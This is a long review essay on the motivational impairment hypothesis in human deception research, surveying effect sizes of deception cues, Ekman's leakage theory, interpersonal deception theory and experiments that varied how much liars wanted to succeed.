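# Motivation, Stakes and the Cues That Liars Give Off

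## What the hypothesis says and how deception cues are measured

Psychologists proposed the motivational impairment hypothesis in the 1980s. It is the claim that people who badly want a lie to succeed give more away in their faces, bodies and voices than people who hardly care, but less in their words. It bears on a long-running dispute about how much the police and the courts can learn from laboratory research on lying.

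In most of that research, an experimenter randomly assigns people, usually students, to lie or tell the truth about an opinion, a feeling or an event they have witnessed. Participants lose nothing if they are not believed, and critics say this is why their lies produce only faint behavioural cues. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) collects several versions of this criticism. Buckley (2012) objected that laboratory subjects lack the motivation to be believed or to escape detection, and held that lies become easier to detect as studies come closer to real life. O'Sullivan and colleagues (2009) called the idea that people detect lies at little better than chance a "mistaken conclusion", because in their view telltale behaviour appears only when a lie matters to the person telling it.

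The critics are right about the typical study. Of the 144 groups of liars and truth tellers that Hartwig and Bond gathered, 86 had no reason to try hard beyond the experimenter's instruction, and 85 were groups of students. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) reviewed 206 documents on how well people spot lies and found a similar pattern. About 55% of the groups had no particular motivation to succeed, and the typical statement lasted 52 seconds. These figures don't show that a murder suspect's lies would be easier to see. That is an empirical question, and the motivational impairment hypothesis makes it precise enough to test.

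### The claim in its exact form

Bella DePaulo and Susan Kirkendol named the motivation impairment effect in a 1989 chapter. Burgoon and Floyd (2000), in *Testing for the Motivation Impairment Effect during Deceptive and Truthful Interaction*, trace the prediction to a 1983 paper by DePaulo, Lanier and Davis. As they quote it, the paper predicts that observers will detect the lies of highly motivated senders more readily than those of less motivated senders "in any condition in which nonverbal cues are available", but less readily when they have only the words. In this literature, a sender is the person who lies or tells the truth, and a judge is the person who tries to say which.

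"Nonverbal" behaviour here includes the voice as well as gesture and expression. Researchers divide behaviour into channels according to how it reaches an observer: visible (face and body), vocal (pitch, pauses) and verbal (the words themselves). Because vocal cues can be heard without seeing the speaker, the hypothesis predicts that motivation will hurt a liar on the telephone as well as in person. It predicts that motivation will help only when the judge reads a transcript or a typed message.

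Retellings tend to omit that second half, the condition about channels. In *The Motivational Enhancement Effect*, Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha summarise earlier research as showing that observers typically catch highly motivated liars more often than unmotivated ones, and they point out that this research had looked only at face-to-face settings. Without that condition, the hypothesis becomes the much broader claim that trying hard to lie always backfires, which DePaulo and her co-workers did not make.

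The full version contains three claims, and each could fail while the others held:

1. Motivation widens the differences between lies and truths in the visible and vocal channels.
2. Motivation narrows the differences between lies and truths in the verbal channel.
3. Judges therefore catch motivated liars more often when they can see or hear them, and less often when they can only read what they said.

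All three concern a gap between lies and truths. Suppose that unmotivated truth tellers fidget three times a minute and unmotivated liars four times, and that under more pressure truth tellers fidget five times and liars six. The motivated liars are visibly more nervous than the unmotivated ones, but a judge is no better able to tell them from truth tellers, who have become more nervous too. An innocent suspect also wants very much to be believed. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people who face huge stakes and worry about their credibility may come to resemble the popular picture of a liar even when they are telling the truth. To support the hypothesis, a study therefore needs truth tellers under the same pressure as its liars.

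The third claim does not follow automatically from the first two, because judges may look at the wrong behaviour or fail to notice the right one. Burgoon and Floyd object that earlier researchers inferred changes in liars' behaviour from judges' accuracy. Judges did better with motivated liars when they had access to nonverbal behaviour, so the researchers concluded that the liars' nonverbal behaviour must have got worse. But the judges could have been relying on rules of thumb, or reacting to a mismatch between words and manner. Burgoon and Floyd argue that testing whether behaviour changes requires measuring the behaviour itself.

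### Motivation and the things that come with it

Motivation is how much a sender wants to be believed. Stakes are what the sender would gain by being believed or lose by being disbelieved. The two usually rise together, but a proud person may try very hard to win a stranger's good opinion, and a bored person may make little effort for a cash prize. Researchers distinguish instrumental incentives, which are money or other material rewards, from identity-relevant incentives, which work on the sender's self-image or reputation. To create the second kind, an experimenter might tell students that people who lie well go on to have successful careers.

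Emotion, meaning the fear, guilt or excitement that a sender feels while speaking, is separate from the motivation to be believed. Someone describing a bereavement can feel strong emotion without caring whether the listener believes the account. The subject of the lie can also vary independently. A student may earn a bonus for lying well about a dull film, while a party guest may conceal a real theft from people who would never think to ask.

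Motivation, stakes, emotion and the gravity of the subject are easy to distinguish in principle, but in the evidence they are nearly inseparable when motivation is high. Hartwig and Bond coded each group of senders for motivation (none, moderate or high), for whether strong emotion accompanied the statement, and for whether the lie concerned feelings or facts. They counted statements from criminal investigations and accounts of traumatic experiences as emotional. Only 16 groups were coded as highly motivated. Most of those senders were lying to cover up a crime and a few were making false allegations of sexual abuse, all in their natural setting, typically a criminal investigation. Their lies therefore combined high motivation, high stakes, strong emotion and a grave subject. If such lies did prove easier to detect, nobody could tell from these cases alone which factor was responsible.

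Loose definitions make the problem worse. Burgoon and Floyd complain that some theorists define motivation partly as an emotional state, or count bodily arousal as a component of it. On such a definition, a trembling voice is part of being motivated, so it cannot also be an effect of motivation, and the hypothesis becomes true by definition. To keep the hypothesis testable, researchers have to measure a sender's motivation independently of the behaviour they hope to explain, for example by the size of the incentive or the sender's own report.

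### Cues and effect sizes

A cue to deception is a behaviour that occurs more often or less often in lies than in truths. For example, if liars give fewer details than truth-tellers, a lack of detail is a cue. Leakage is a narrower term for unintended behaviour that reveals what a liar is trying to hide.

Researchers express the size of a cue as an effect size, d. They take the average amount of the behaviour in lies, subtract the average amount in truths, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the behaviour varies from one statement to the next. Suppose liars touch their faces an average of 5.2 times a minute and truth tellers 5.0 times, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Then d is 0.2 divided by 2, or 0.10. A positive d means the behaviour is greater in lies than in truths, and a negative d means the reverse. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers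 compare face-touching with pitch or sentence length, which are measured in different units.

One experiment with forty students gives a rough estimate of d, so reviewers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis, which pools their results and normally gives more weight to larger and more precise studies. The number of independent estimates in a pooled result is called k. A d of 0.30 with a k of 3 could easily disappear when a fourth study is added.

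Pooling also lets reviewers look for moderators, conditions that change the size or direction of an effect. According to the hypothesis, motivation is one. Reviewers can test this in two ways. In a within-study comparison, one experimenter gives some senders an incentive and others none, and holds everything else constant. A between-study comparison sets studies with motivated senders against studies without them. It draws on far more data, and only it can include real suspects, since no experimenter can randomly assign people to face a murder charge. But it is considerably weaker evidence, because a study of police interviews also differs from a study of undergraduates in the speakers' ages, the length of the statements, the questioning and much else.

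### From an effect size to an accuracy

An effect size means little to most readers until they know how many lies the cue would help to catch. We can calculate this with a little algebra if we make some simplifying assumptions. We assume that half the statements are lies and that the cue follows a normal, bell-shaped curve among both truths and lies. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with the curve for truths centred at 0 and the curve for lies centred at d.

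A judge who sees only this cue does best by choosing a cut-off and calling everything above it a lie. With equal numbers on each side, the best cut-off is where the two curves cross, halfway between the centres at d/2. A truth falls below that point with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution: the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A lie falls above it with the same probability, because the picture is symmetrical. So the judge's overall accuracy is

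accuracy = Φ(d/2)

For a negative d the judge calls the low values lies, and the formula applies to the size of d without its sign.

| d | Best accuracy from the cue | Correct out of 200 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.10 | 52% | 104 |
| 0.20 | 54% | 108 |
| 0.59 | 62% | 123 |
| 0.93 | 68% | 136 |
| 2.00 | 84% | 168 |

Under these assumptions, the figures are upper limits, because reaching them requires the judge to know which way the cue points, know where to put the cut-off, and measure the behaviour without error. Even with a d of 0.59, which many psychologists would regard as respectable, more than a third of the judgements would be wrong.

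This formula does not work for every d in this literature. Bond and DePaulo report that human judges average 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and that the same judges have a mean d of about 0.40. The formula would convert that d to 58%. The two reported figures are still consistent, because Bond and DePaulo divide by the spread among judges, while the d of a cue is calculated by dividing by the spread among statements. On the scale used for cues, 54% accuracy corresponds to a d of about 0.20.

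### How faint the cues are

The standard inventory of cues is *Cues to Deception*, a meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues (2003) that combines 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 independent samples of senders. Liars were less forthcoming than truth tellers, told less compelling stories, made a worse impression and seemed more tense. Their accounts also had fewer of the small imperfections that ordinary stories contain. Many other behaviours had only a weak link to lying, or no discernible link. Across the 88 cues with enough data to analyse, the median d, ignoring its sign, was 0.10.

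By the formula, the median cue gives the right judgment 52% of the time, or four more correct judgments in 200 than a coin toss would. A median over all senders could still hide a minority who give off strong cues, and DePaulo and colleagues reported more pronounced cues among senders with a motive to succeed. The figure therefore does not refute the critics' objection, but it does show how much room there is for motivation to strengthen the cues.

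Weak cues can also add up. If several cues are uncorrelated and each fits the bell-curve assumptions, their combined d is the square root of the sum of their squared d values. Ten cues of 0.10 each give a combined d of about 0.32, enough to classify about 56% of statements correctly as lies or truths. About 86 such cues would be needed to reach 0.93. However, real cues are often correlated, since a tense speaker may fidget and sound strained at the same time.

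Hartwig and Bond collected studies in which researchers had predicted lying from two or more cues at once. The average correlation between prediction and truth was 0.52. This overstates how well the equations would predict new lies, because the researchers had fitted each one to statements whose truth they already knew. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would fall to 0.42 on new statements. With equal numbers of lies and truths, a correlation r converts to a d of 2r/√(1 − r²), so 0.42 corresponds to a d of 0.93. They estimated that the equations would classify 67.86% of new statements correctly.

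The studies used between ten and eleven cues on average, far too few to reach that level if each cue's effect were only 0.10, so some cues must have been much stronger than the median in the 2003 inventory. In the 114 samples where Hartwig and Bond could identify the strongest single cue, it correlated with lying at 0.43 on average, although picking the best cue after seeing the results also inflates that number. Adding more cues to an equation did not significantly change how well it performed.

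Detectability, or how well someone can tell lies from truths, therefore depends on who is judging and what evidence they have. An equation that weighs several cues would get about 68% right, while a person listening to a stranger gets 54%. Hartwig and Bond caution against attributing the whole gap to human failure. The equation's makers had a large batch of statements from similar situations and knew in advance which were lies, whereas a judge in an experiment hears one stranger talk for a minute or so.

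## Why wanting to succeed might betray a liar

Cues to lying are weak on average but vary a good deal from study to study, and the motivational impairment hypothesis is one explanation for the variation. It has several steps, and a theorist can accept any one of them and still reject the next. According to the hypothesis, an incentive makes liars more afraid of getting caught and more determined to control how they come across. They are much better at controlling their words than their face, body and voice. Behavior that they fail to control, or that looks stiff because they are controlling it, then gives them away.

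### From the incentive to the fear

Paul Ekman's *Telling Lies* (1992) says that liars fear detection more when the stakes are higher. Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expression, found this fear hard to create in a laboratory. In 1970 he began showing people gruesome medical films and asking them to hide their feelings, but the experiment failed at first because nobody tried very hard. He then recruited student nurses, who would have to hide distress in their work, and told them this was a chance to practise. While watching films of burns and an amputation, they had to convince an interviewer that they were seeing something pleasant, such as flowers in a park.

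The nurses all had high grades and excellent references, yet some hid their feelings very well and others could not hide them at all. In interviews afterwards, some said they had always had trouble lying about their feelings. Ekman writes that such people are certain everyone can see through them. Others had fooled their parents and teachers since childhood and felt no fear of getting caught. The same incentive can therefore frighten one person and leave another calm. Practice also reduces the fear, and Ekman gives the example of a husband on his fourteenth affair, who won't worry much about getting caught. According to Ekman, the fear increases when the listener is suspicious or hard to fool, and when the liar faces punishment as well as the loss of a reward.

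Ekman thinks the effect of fear on a lie depends on how strong the fear is. Mild fear helps by keeping the liar alert, moderate fear can produce signs that a skilled observer notices, and strong fear can bring about the exposure the liar dreads. If he is right, a small incentive could improve a lie that a large one would ruin. An experiment that compares no prize with a modest prize might then correctly find that motivation helps liars, even if it gives them away in a murder investigation.

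Guilt often falls as fear rises. When a profession or an institution authorises a lie, the liar has less to feel guilty about but may have more to lose by failing. Ekman believed the nurses he studied felt a great deal of fear and no guilt about deceiving. An experimenter who tells students that lying well is a career skill may likewise strengthen any cues that come from fear and weaken any that come from guilt.

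Liars must also feel more fear than truth tellers do for fear to produce a cue. Ekman considers it nearly impossible to distinguish an innocent person's fear of being disbelieved from a guilty person's fear of being caught. Polygraph operators try to solve this problem with a card trick. The suspect picks a card and denies having it, and the operator identifies it, supposedly from the machine's readings. Some operators use a marked deck to make sure they name the right card. They hope that trusting the machine will relax an innocent suspect and worry a guilty one. Raising the stakes doesn't create this difference, because it gives both suspects more to fear.

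### Why control might fail on some channels

Ekman and Friesen (1969) made the classic argument about channels in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*. They compared the face, the hands, and the legs and feet on how fast each can send a message, how many distinguishable patterns it can produce, and how visible it is. The face ranks highest and the feet lowest. Because other people watch faces and comment on them, everyone learns to monitor their own. Hardly anyone comments on feet, so people pay little attention to their own and get little practice at controlling them.

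Ekman and Friesen concluded that the order reverses when someone lies. The legs and feet should be a good source of leakage, the hands an intermediate one, and the face the poorest. They made an exception for micro expressions, which flash across the face before the person can suppress them and which most observers miss.

If motivated liars concentrate on controlling the parts of the body they expect others to watch, their faces may become more convincing while their feet become less so. A judge who looks only at the face would then do worse with motivated liars, even though nonverbal cues were available. This doesn't fit well with a hypothesis that treats the face and body as one visible channel.

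The argument also seems to assume that the liar has an emotion to hide. In 1974 Ekman and Friesen reported that observers could detect deception better from the body than from the face. A later dissertation, *Detecting Deceptive Communication from Verbal, Visual and Paralinguistic Cues*, replicated this for statements about feelings but not about a factual event. A bank clerk who calmly gives a false date may have little emotion to reveal.

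Ekman and Friesen restricted their theory to lies with something important at stake, and explicitly excluded white lies and casual games. They therefore explain why a liar who cares might leak. The further claim that leakage keeps growing as the liar cares more comes from the motivational impairment hypothesis.

*Nonverbal Behavior and Self-Presentation* (DePaulo, 1992) gives broader reasons that also cover the voice. Sudden fear triggers movements in the facial muscles, but it does not make a person say any particular sentence. Speakers hear their own words exactly as listeners do, but their tone of voice sounds different to them because the sound reaches their ears by another route. People can also leave a subject out of a conversation, but they always have some facial expression and posture, and someone who tries to sit perfectly still just looks inhibited.

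However, people's control over their words and their manner differs only in degree. DePaulo holds that most adults can regulate their nonverbal behaviour and improve with practice. She describes a study in which experienced salespeople pitched products they liked and products they disliked. Judges who could usually detect the lies of less experienced people could not detect the salespeople's lies at all, even after a hint to listen to the tone of voice. If experience can bring the voice under control, the hypothesis should hold better for novices than for professionals.

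### How trying harder could make things worse

DePaulo describes two ways a motivated liar's efforts can backfire. Some liars suppress their expressions and end up looking and sounding like people with something to hide. Others try to control every detail of their behaviour, which tends to fail because people are not normally aware of the separate movements that make up a natural performance, and so cannot reproduce them on purpose.

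The second problem closely resembles choking under pressure, a term associated with the psychologist Roy Baumeister's work in the 1980s. In his account, a strong incentive can harm a skilled performance by making people focus on actions they normally do automatically. DePaulo gives the example of would-be executives who know that a steady voice conveys competence, but who may care so much about sounding competent that their voices waver.

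But those executives may well be competent, and they may be telling the truth. DePaulo notes that strong motivation can spoil a nonverbal performance even when nobody is lying. Choking alone would therefore make motivated truth tellers stiff and hesitant too, leaving the gap between lies and truths unchanged. The hypothesis therefore has to explain why liars would choke more than truth tellers.

*Cues to Deception*, by DePaulo and her colleagues, offers an explanation based on self-presentation. Liars and truth tellers are both trying to create an impression, but liars know that theirs is false, so they commit to it less fully and have to produce it more deliberately. If deliberate control disrupts a performance, extra pressure should do more damage to liars, who already rely on that control. This is plausible, but it requires the damage to grow faster for liars than for truth tellers, and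 an honest suspect who fears conviction may also start rehearsing every sentence.

### Reputation and money

DePaulo and her colleagues also used the self-presentation account to predict that cues would be stronger when senders had an identity-relevant incentive than when they had an instrumental one, such as a cash prize. People who fail at something they believe reflects their ability or character learn something unwelcome about themselves, and that threat should make them more self-conscious than the risk of missing out on money.

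DePaulo's earlier discussion of social anxiety suggests how wanting to succeed might betray a liar. People become socially anxious when they badly want to make a particular impression and doubt that they can. They fidget, stutter and let silences run on, or they retreat into safe behaviour such as nodding and smiling. Telling students that successful people are good liars could make quite a few of them anxious in this way, whereas offering them a few dollars probably would not.

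The kind of incentive is hard to separate from its strength, though. If the students thinking about their careers gave off more cues than those thinking about the money, they might simply have cared more about succeeding. Money can also matter for reasons unrelated to its value. One of Ekman's examples is a poker player in a penny-ante game who wants to trounce a rival for his girlfriend's affection. To show that identity itself matters, an experimenter would need two groups that were equally motivated to succeed, but for different reasons.

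### More movement or less?

The best-known list of mechanisms comes from a 1981 chapter by Miron Zuckerman, DePaulo and Robert Rosenthal. They proposed that four factors produce cues to deception: physiological arousal, emotions such as fear and guilt, the mental effort of constructing a lie, and the attempt to control one's behaviour. A stronger incentive could increase all four, but they don't all change behaviour in the same direction.

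Theories make conflicting predictions about liars' hand and foot movements. According to a 2007 meta-analysis by Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt, arousal should make liars move more, while trying to control their behaviour should make them move less. Thinking hard may also reduce movement. Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, lists paused gestures and a rigid posture among the possible signs of mental effort.

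| Mechanism | What a stronger incentive would increase | Expected movement in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Bodily activation | More |
| Emotion | Fear, and sometimes guilt | More self-touching and restless leg movement |
| Thinking effort | Work spent building and checking the story | Fewer gestures |
| Attempted control | Effort to look calm | Less, possibly to the point of stiffness |

The entry for emotion follows Ekman and Friesen, who expected an uncomfortable liar to scratch, pick at a fingernail or shift restlessly.

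Opposing mechanisms can also cancel out. Suppose arousal raises liars' foot movements by 0.30 standard deviations and attempted control lowers them by 0.30. The measured d is then zero, even though the incentive had two real effects. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of counting any change as a success, attributing an increase to arousal and a decrease to control. The hypothesis can fail only if they commit to a direction before looking at the data.

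It would help to count gestures that illustrate speech separately from self-touching. Ekman and Friesen distinguish the two and expect a liar to show too few of the former and perhaps more of the latter, so a single count of "hand movements" may show no difference. Vocal pitch is a more direct test of arousal, because fear tends to raise it and speakers find it hard to keep down.

### The case that motivation helps

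Interpersonal deception theory, which the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out in 1996, instead treats liars as active participants in a conversation who plan what to say, watch how the listener reacts and adjust. Its proponents accept that some signs of arousal slip out involuntarily but deny that these dominate a liar's behavior. They see no reason why people should be able to manage their words strategically but not their manner.

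Burgoon and Floyd gather the evidence for this view. In one set of studies, deceivers reported trying to look normal and hide their nervousness. They also got their partners to talk more and answer questions first, which gave them time to think and an answer to imitate. Other researchers found that deceivers laughed and smiled more, and that those with time to plan could keep their pauses before answering short. Deceivers who sensed a negative reaction adjusted how involved and pleasant they seemed until they acted more like people telling the truth.

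If people can do all this, wanting to succeed should make them do it better. In a 1995 study that Burgoon and Floyd cite, observers thought the most motivated deceivers were the most successful, but among the deceivers themselves, both the most and the least motivated believed they had done well. Burgoon and Floyd predict that motivation will usually improve both words and manner for truth tellers as well as liars, so they think the effect has little to do with deception itself.

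They also draw on a critique that Burgoon presented in 1998. She argued that most experimenters had divided senders into high- and low-motivation groups without checking whether the incentive had worked. When the results matched their predictions, researchers took this as proof that the groups had differed in motivation. The division also treats everyone within a group as equally motivated, which Ekman's study of nurses makes hard to believe. This is a good objection, but it also applies to experiments that find no impairment, because an unchecked incentive may have failed to motivate anyone.

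The rival theory also has gaps. A liar who seems lively and pleasant may still give himself away by speaking at a higher pitch. Burgoon and Floyd also predict that as motivation rises, judges will become less accurate about truths as well as lies. This makes sense for lies, but a truth teller who performs better should be easier to believe, so judges should become more accurate about truths.

In Burgoon's less sweeping 2015 version, motivation should help with well-practised behaviour and interfere with less practised behaviour, until emotion overwhelms the speaker and damages both words and manner. The point at which this happens depends on the speaker's skill and experience. This can explain both the smooth salesperson and the terrified first-time liar, but it can also explain almost any other result unless researchers measure the speakers' skill in advance.

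### Results that would tell the accounts apart

The motivational impairment hypothesis, general choking and interpersonal deception theory predict different effects of raising motivation:

| Account | Truth tellers' manner | Liars' manner | Liars' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivational impairment | Little change | Worse | Better |
| General choking | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Usually better | Usually better | Usually better |

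Motivational impairment and interpersonal deception theory both predict that motivated liars will choose their words better, so transcripts cannot show which is right. Comparing how much liars' manner changes relative to truth tellers' would decide between them. Extreme pressure would provide another test. Burgoon expects liars' words to deteriorate along with their manner once emotion takes over, whereas the impairment hypothesis, as originally stated, places no such limit on the verbal advantage.

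Studying how liars respond to a suspicious listener would also be informative. Ekman's reasoning implies that suspicion adds to the liar's fear and should increase leakage. Buller and Burgoon's implies that a liar who notices suspicion learns that the performance needs work. Burgoon, Buller and colleagues tested the effects of suspicion in *Interpersonal Deception* by pairing friends and strangers for interviews and making some of the interviewers suspicious. Participants perceived deceit when it was present, so any adjustments the liars made did not hide it completely.

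The two accounts also differ on how cues should change during a conversation. If fear drives the behaviour, cues should persist or grow as the questioning continues, but if liars learn from the listener's reactions, the cues should fade. Burgoon reports that deceivers found dialogue harder than monologue at first, but that it became easier as they shared the talking and adapted to their partners. The typical statement in Bond and DePaulo's review lasted 52 seconds, which leaves very little time to adapt.

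## Experiments that varied how much liars wanted to succeed

In experiments on the motivational impairment hypothesis, judges usually rate how sincere each statement seems. The detectability of lies in a given channel is then the gap between two averages:

gap = average sincerity rating for truths − average sincerity rating for lies

According to the hypothesis, motivation widens this gap when judges can see or hear the sender and narrows it when they only read a transcript. Researchers call this reversal a crossover. A statistical test may show only that the effect of motivation differs between channels. That is not enough to establish a crossover, because the effect would also differ if motivated liars did better in transcripts and no worse on video.

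### The crossover

Hartwig and Bond report that a 1983 study by DePaulo, Lanier and Davis found motivated senders' lies harder to detect from the words alone but easier to detect when nonverbal cues were available. DePaulo's team had predicted this reversal, which makes it more persuasive than a pattern noticed afterwards.

Woodworth and colleagues describe a study in which DePaulo's group had senders lie to a panel of judges. Highly motivated senders fooled judges more often than less motivated ones when the judges had a verbatim typed transcript, but less often when the judges could also hear and see them. A strength of the method is that the transcript and the recording preserve the same performance, so senders cannot have behaved differently for readers and viewers. However, the transcripts contained speech composed aloud, whereas liars in typed-chat experiments can edit a message before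 sending it.

DePaulo's group suggested two reasons for the reversal. Words may be easier to control than manner, or motivated senders may concentrate so hard on their words that they neglect everything else. Rehearsal could help to decide between these explanations. Liars who have memorised their story should have more attention to spare for face and voice, so rehearsal should improve their manner much more if the second explanation is right.

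In 1981, Krauss ran one of the earliest experiments that manipulated motivation. According to Hartwig and Bond, the more motivated senders were less able to convince observers. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit if pressure made everyone less convincing, including truth tellers.

In 1988 DePaulo, Kirkendol, Tang and O'Brien published replications and extensions of the effect, and Hartwig and Bond also cite a 1991 study by DePaulo, LeMay and Epstein as support. DePaulo concluded from the work up to 1989 that observers find motivated people's lies more obvious, and that the liars' manner, not their words, gives them away. She was an author of every study in this series except Krauss's. Repeated success in one research group is stronger evidence than a single result, but the experiments may share instructions, kinds of sender or scoring methods, and any flaw in those would recur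 across studies.

Researchers still cite the crossover as an established observation. *Nonverbal cues to deception*, a 2024 mock-crime study with a Chinese sample, states in its introduction that highly motivated liars control their words better than their nonverbal behavior and so leak more cues than less motivated liars. The results of the experiments, including one from DePaulo's own group, are less clear-cut.

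### Lying to people worth impressing

DePaulo, Stone and Lassiter (1985), in *Telling ingratiating lies*, varied motivation by changing the listener and the purpose of the lie. Male and female senders described their opinions on four controversial issues to another person, the target. Each sender sincerely agreed with the target on one issue and sincerely disagreed on another. The sender told what the researchers called an ingratiating lie by pretending to agree on a third issue, and pretended to disagree on the fourth. Groups of judges then rated the sincerity of each message from a transcript, an audiotape, a silent videotape or a videotape with sound.

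Burgoon and Floyd recount the reasoning that senders who want to make a good impression should try harder with the opposite sex than with their own, and harder with attractive people than with unattractive ones. Pretending to agree also has a more obvious social benefit than pretending to disagree. Participants received no prizes or warnings.

| Comparison | What judges perceived | Where the effect was strongest |
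|---|---|---|
| Opposite-sex or same-sex target | Lies to the opposite sex were easier to detect | All three channels with nonverbal cues |
| Pretended agreement or pretended disagreement | Pretended agreement was easier to detect, particularly with attractive targets | The two channels with a picture |
| Attractive or unattractive target | Senders seemed less sincere to attractive targets, both when lying and when telling the truth | Channels with nonverbal cues |

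The results for opposite-sex targets are close to what the hypothesis predicts. Those for pretended agreement fit it less well, because the effect was strongest when judges could see the sender, and the hypothesis predicts that motivated liars will also give themselves away by voice. The overall effect of attractiveness looks more like choking under pressure. People talking to someone attractive came across as less sincere even when they meant what they said, so a judge who took this as a sign of lying would have mistaken honest people for liars.

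DePaulo argued in her later review that people should be better at feigning positive attitudes than negative ones, because they get far more practice at it in everyday life. If practice were all that mattered, judges should have found pretended agreement harder to detect than pretended disagreement, but they found it easier. Something about wanting to please may have outweighed the benefit of practice.

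Each sender told both truths and lies to the same target, so the honest statements came under the same social pressure as the lies, a control that many experiments lack. However, the researchers inferred the senders' motivation from the situation. A student talking to an attractive stranger may be shy or distracted, and either could change the student's manner without any stronger desire to be believed. Judges also detected women's lies more readily than men's, so the mix of men and women among the senders can affect how detectable an experiment's lies are.

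### Friends and strangers in conversation

Burgoon and Floyd measured motivation, which earlier researchers had assumed. They analysed how 64 undergraduate senders behaved while each talked with a partner of the same sex. Half of the pairs were friends or acquaintances of at least six months, and the rest were strangers. The pairs discussed five topics, including a recent mistake and the most unpleasant job they had ever had to do. After a truthful warm-up, the senders followed colour-coded cards, telling the truth on two topics and deceiving their partners on two. Half of them lied first. They could use any form of deception, including evasion and omission.

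Before the conversation, senders rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to them to deceive their partner successfully, get along with their partner, and control their own nerves. Afterwards, both people watched recordings of one truthful and one deceptive discussion. The partners rated the senders' words, manner and truthfulness, and the senders rated how carefully they had monitored their partners' reactions. Three trained coders separately rated how involved, dominant and pleasant the senders seemed.

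Among senders who lied after telling the truth, those who most wanted to deceive successfully gave more complete, clear and direct answers (a correlation of 0.41), which agrees with the verbal half of the hypothesis. But when Burgoon and Floyd combined truths and lies across the whole sample, this motivation was not significantly related to any of their measures of nonverbal behaviour.

Most of the evidence that motivation improves a sender's manner came from the monitoring scores. Senders who reported more monitoring seemed more involved to the coders, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.32 on the two topics, and made a better impression on their partners, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.24. Senders who worried about their nerves seemed less pleasant and less dominant, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.29. Both patterns appeared with truths and lies combined.

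Burgoon and Floyd took this as evidence that motivation generally helps, but the monitoring scores are a weak basis for that conclusion. Senders gave these ratings after watching themselves on tape, so those who saw themselves looking lively and attentive might well have concluded that they had been paying attention. Watching a partner's reactions is also different from wanting to be believed. The rating closest to the hypothesis, how important it was to senders to deceive successfully, gave far less support to either side.

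The sample was also small. With 32 senders in each order, a correlation had to reach about 0.30 to be significant, and the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. Burgoon and Floyd reported roughly 200 correlations within the two orders and flagged results in either direction by a one-tailed test. About 20 would have passed by chance if motivation had no effect, so no single correlation deserves much weight.

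Detection error was the distance between the sender's own truthfulness rating and the partner's guess. On the earlier of the two rated topics, partners made larger errors when senders cared more about the relationship or reported more monitoring, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.31. The motivational impairment hypothesis predicts the opposite for people talking face to face.

The comparison between friends and strangers gave a different result. Friends rated successful deception as more important than strangers did (9.08 against 8.04 out of 10), so by this measure they were more motivated liars. When the lies came after the truths, friends' guesses were off by an average of 3.33 points and strangers' by 6.17. Taken alone, this looks like motivational impairment, because the people who cared more about getting away with a lie were easier to catch.

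Burgoon and Floyd attribute the difference to what friends know about each other, and perhaps to the contrast with the truthful answers that the friend had just heard. Neither partners nor coders noticed worse nonverbal behaviour in friends' lies, and the advantage did not appear on every topic. Their explanation is convincing, because someone who knows that you have never worked in a restaurant will not believe a story about your awful job as a waiter, however well you tell it. But if familiarity can have such a large effect on detection, friendship is a poor substitute for an incentive, and we can learn little about motivation from the rest of the comparison between friends and strangers.

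In a third pattern, partners of senders who were anxious to control their nerves tended to be suspicious. They judged lies more accurately in some conditions but truths less accurately, as happens when a judge starts to disbelieve a person in general. In an experiment that scored only the lies, this could easily have looked like better lie detection.

### Interviews about a mock crime

Burgoon returned to the problem two decades later with a stronger test, reported in *Factors that facilitate or impair kinesic and vocalic nonverbal behaviors during interpersonal deception* (Burgoon, Hamel and colleagues, 2020). Participants committed or watched a mock crime, then either lied or told the truth to a trained interviewer. Some were highly motivated and others were not. The interviews took place face to face, by voice alone or by text.

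Motivated interviewees moved their faces and bodies more and made more vocalised pauses and stumbles, whether or not they were lying. Deceivers gestured and moved less than truth tellers and used more fillers such as "um". These results suggest that motivation and deception affect behaviour separately, and that an observer could easily confuse their effects.

Motivation and deception both increase hesitation, so an honest person with a lot to lose may hesitate as much as a liar with nothing to lose. If motivation makes people more animated and lying makes them stiller, a highly motivated liar may move roughly as much as a relaxed truth teller. An interviewer therefore needs to know how motivated a person is before interpreting either behaviour as a sign of lying.

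The finding that motivation changed people "regardless of veracity" counts against the hypothesis, which requires motivation to impair liars more than truth tellers. It also agrees with Burgoon's account of earlier studies by her group in which the lies had consequences. Those studies found both impairment and improvement, in words and in manner, and sometimes motivated truth tellers changed their behaviour most.

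The interviews only partly support Burgoon's theory that liars are skilled and adaptable, because deceivers used more fillers as the interview went on. Burgoon and colleagues also found other changes from one phase to the next, and for this reason they warn against relying too heavily on nonverbal behaviour. An "um" early in an interview may not mean the same thing as one much later.

Deceivers reported more motivation, unpleasant arousal, mental effort and attempts at control than truth tellers did, and the differences were greatest when the interviewer could see or hear them. So the medium affected the liars as well as the evidence available to a judge. Studies that turn one recorded conversation into a transcript, an audiotape and a video can't capture the effect on liars, because the sender has finished speaking before the researchers remove the sound or the picture. Researchers can use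 these transcripts to study what the words of a spoken lie reveal, but they need text interviews to study how people lie when they know that only their words will count.

### How much more did the motivated senders care?

The mock-crime result also suggests that motivation is hard to hold constant, because liars may want to succeed more than truth tellers even when both receive the same incentive. People with nothing to hide often assume that they will be believed without much effort, and truth tellers may do the same. Differences between motivated liars and motivated truth tellers could then partly reflect how motivated each group was.

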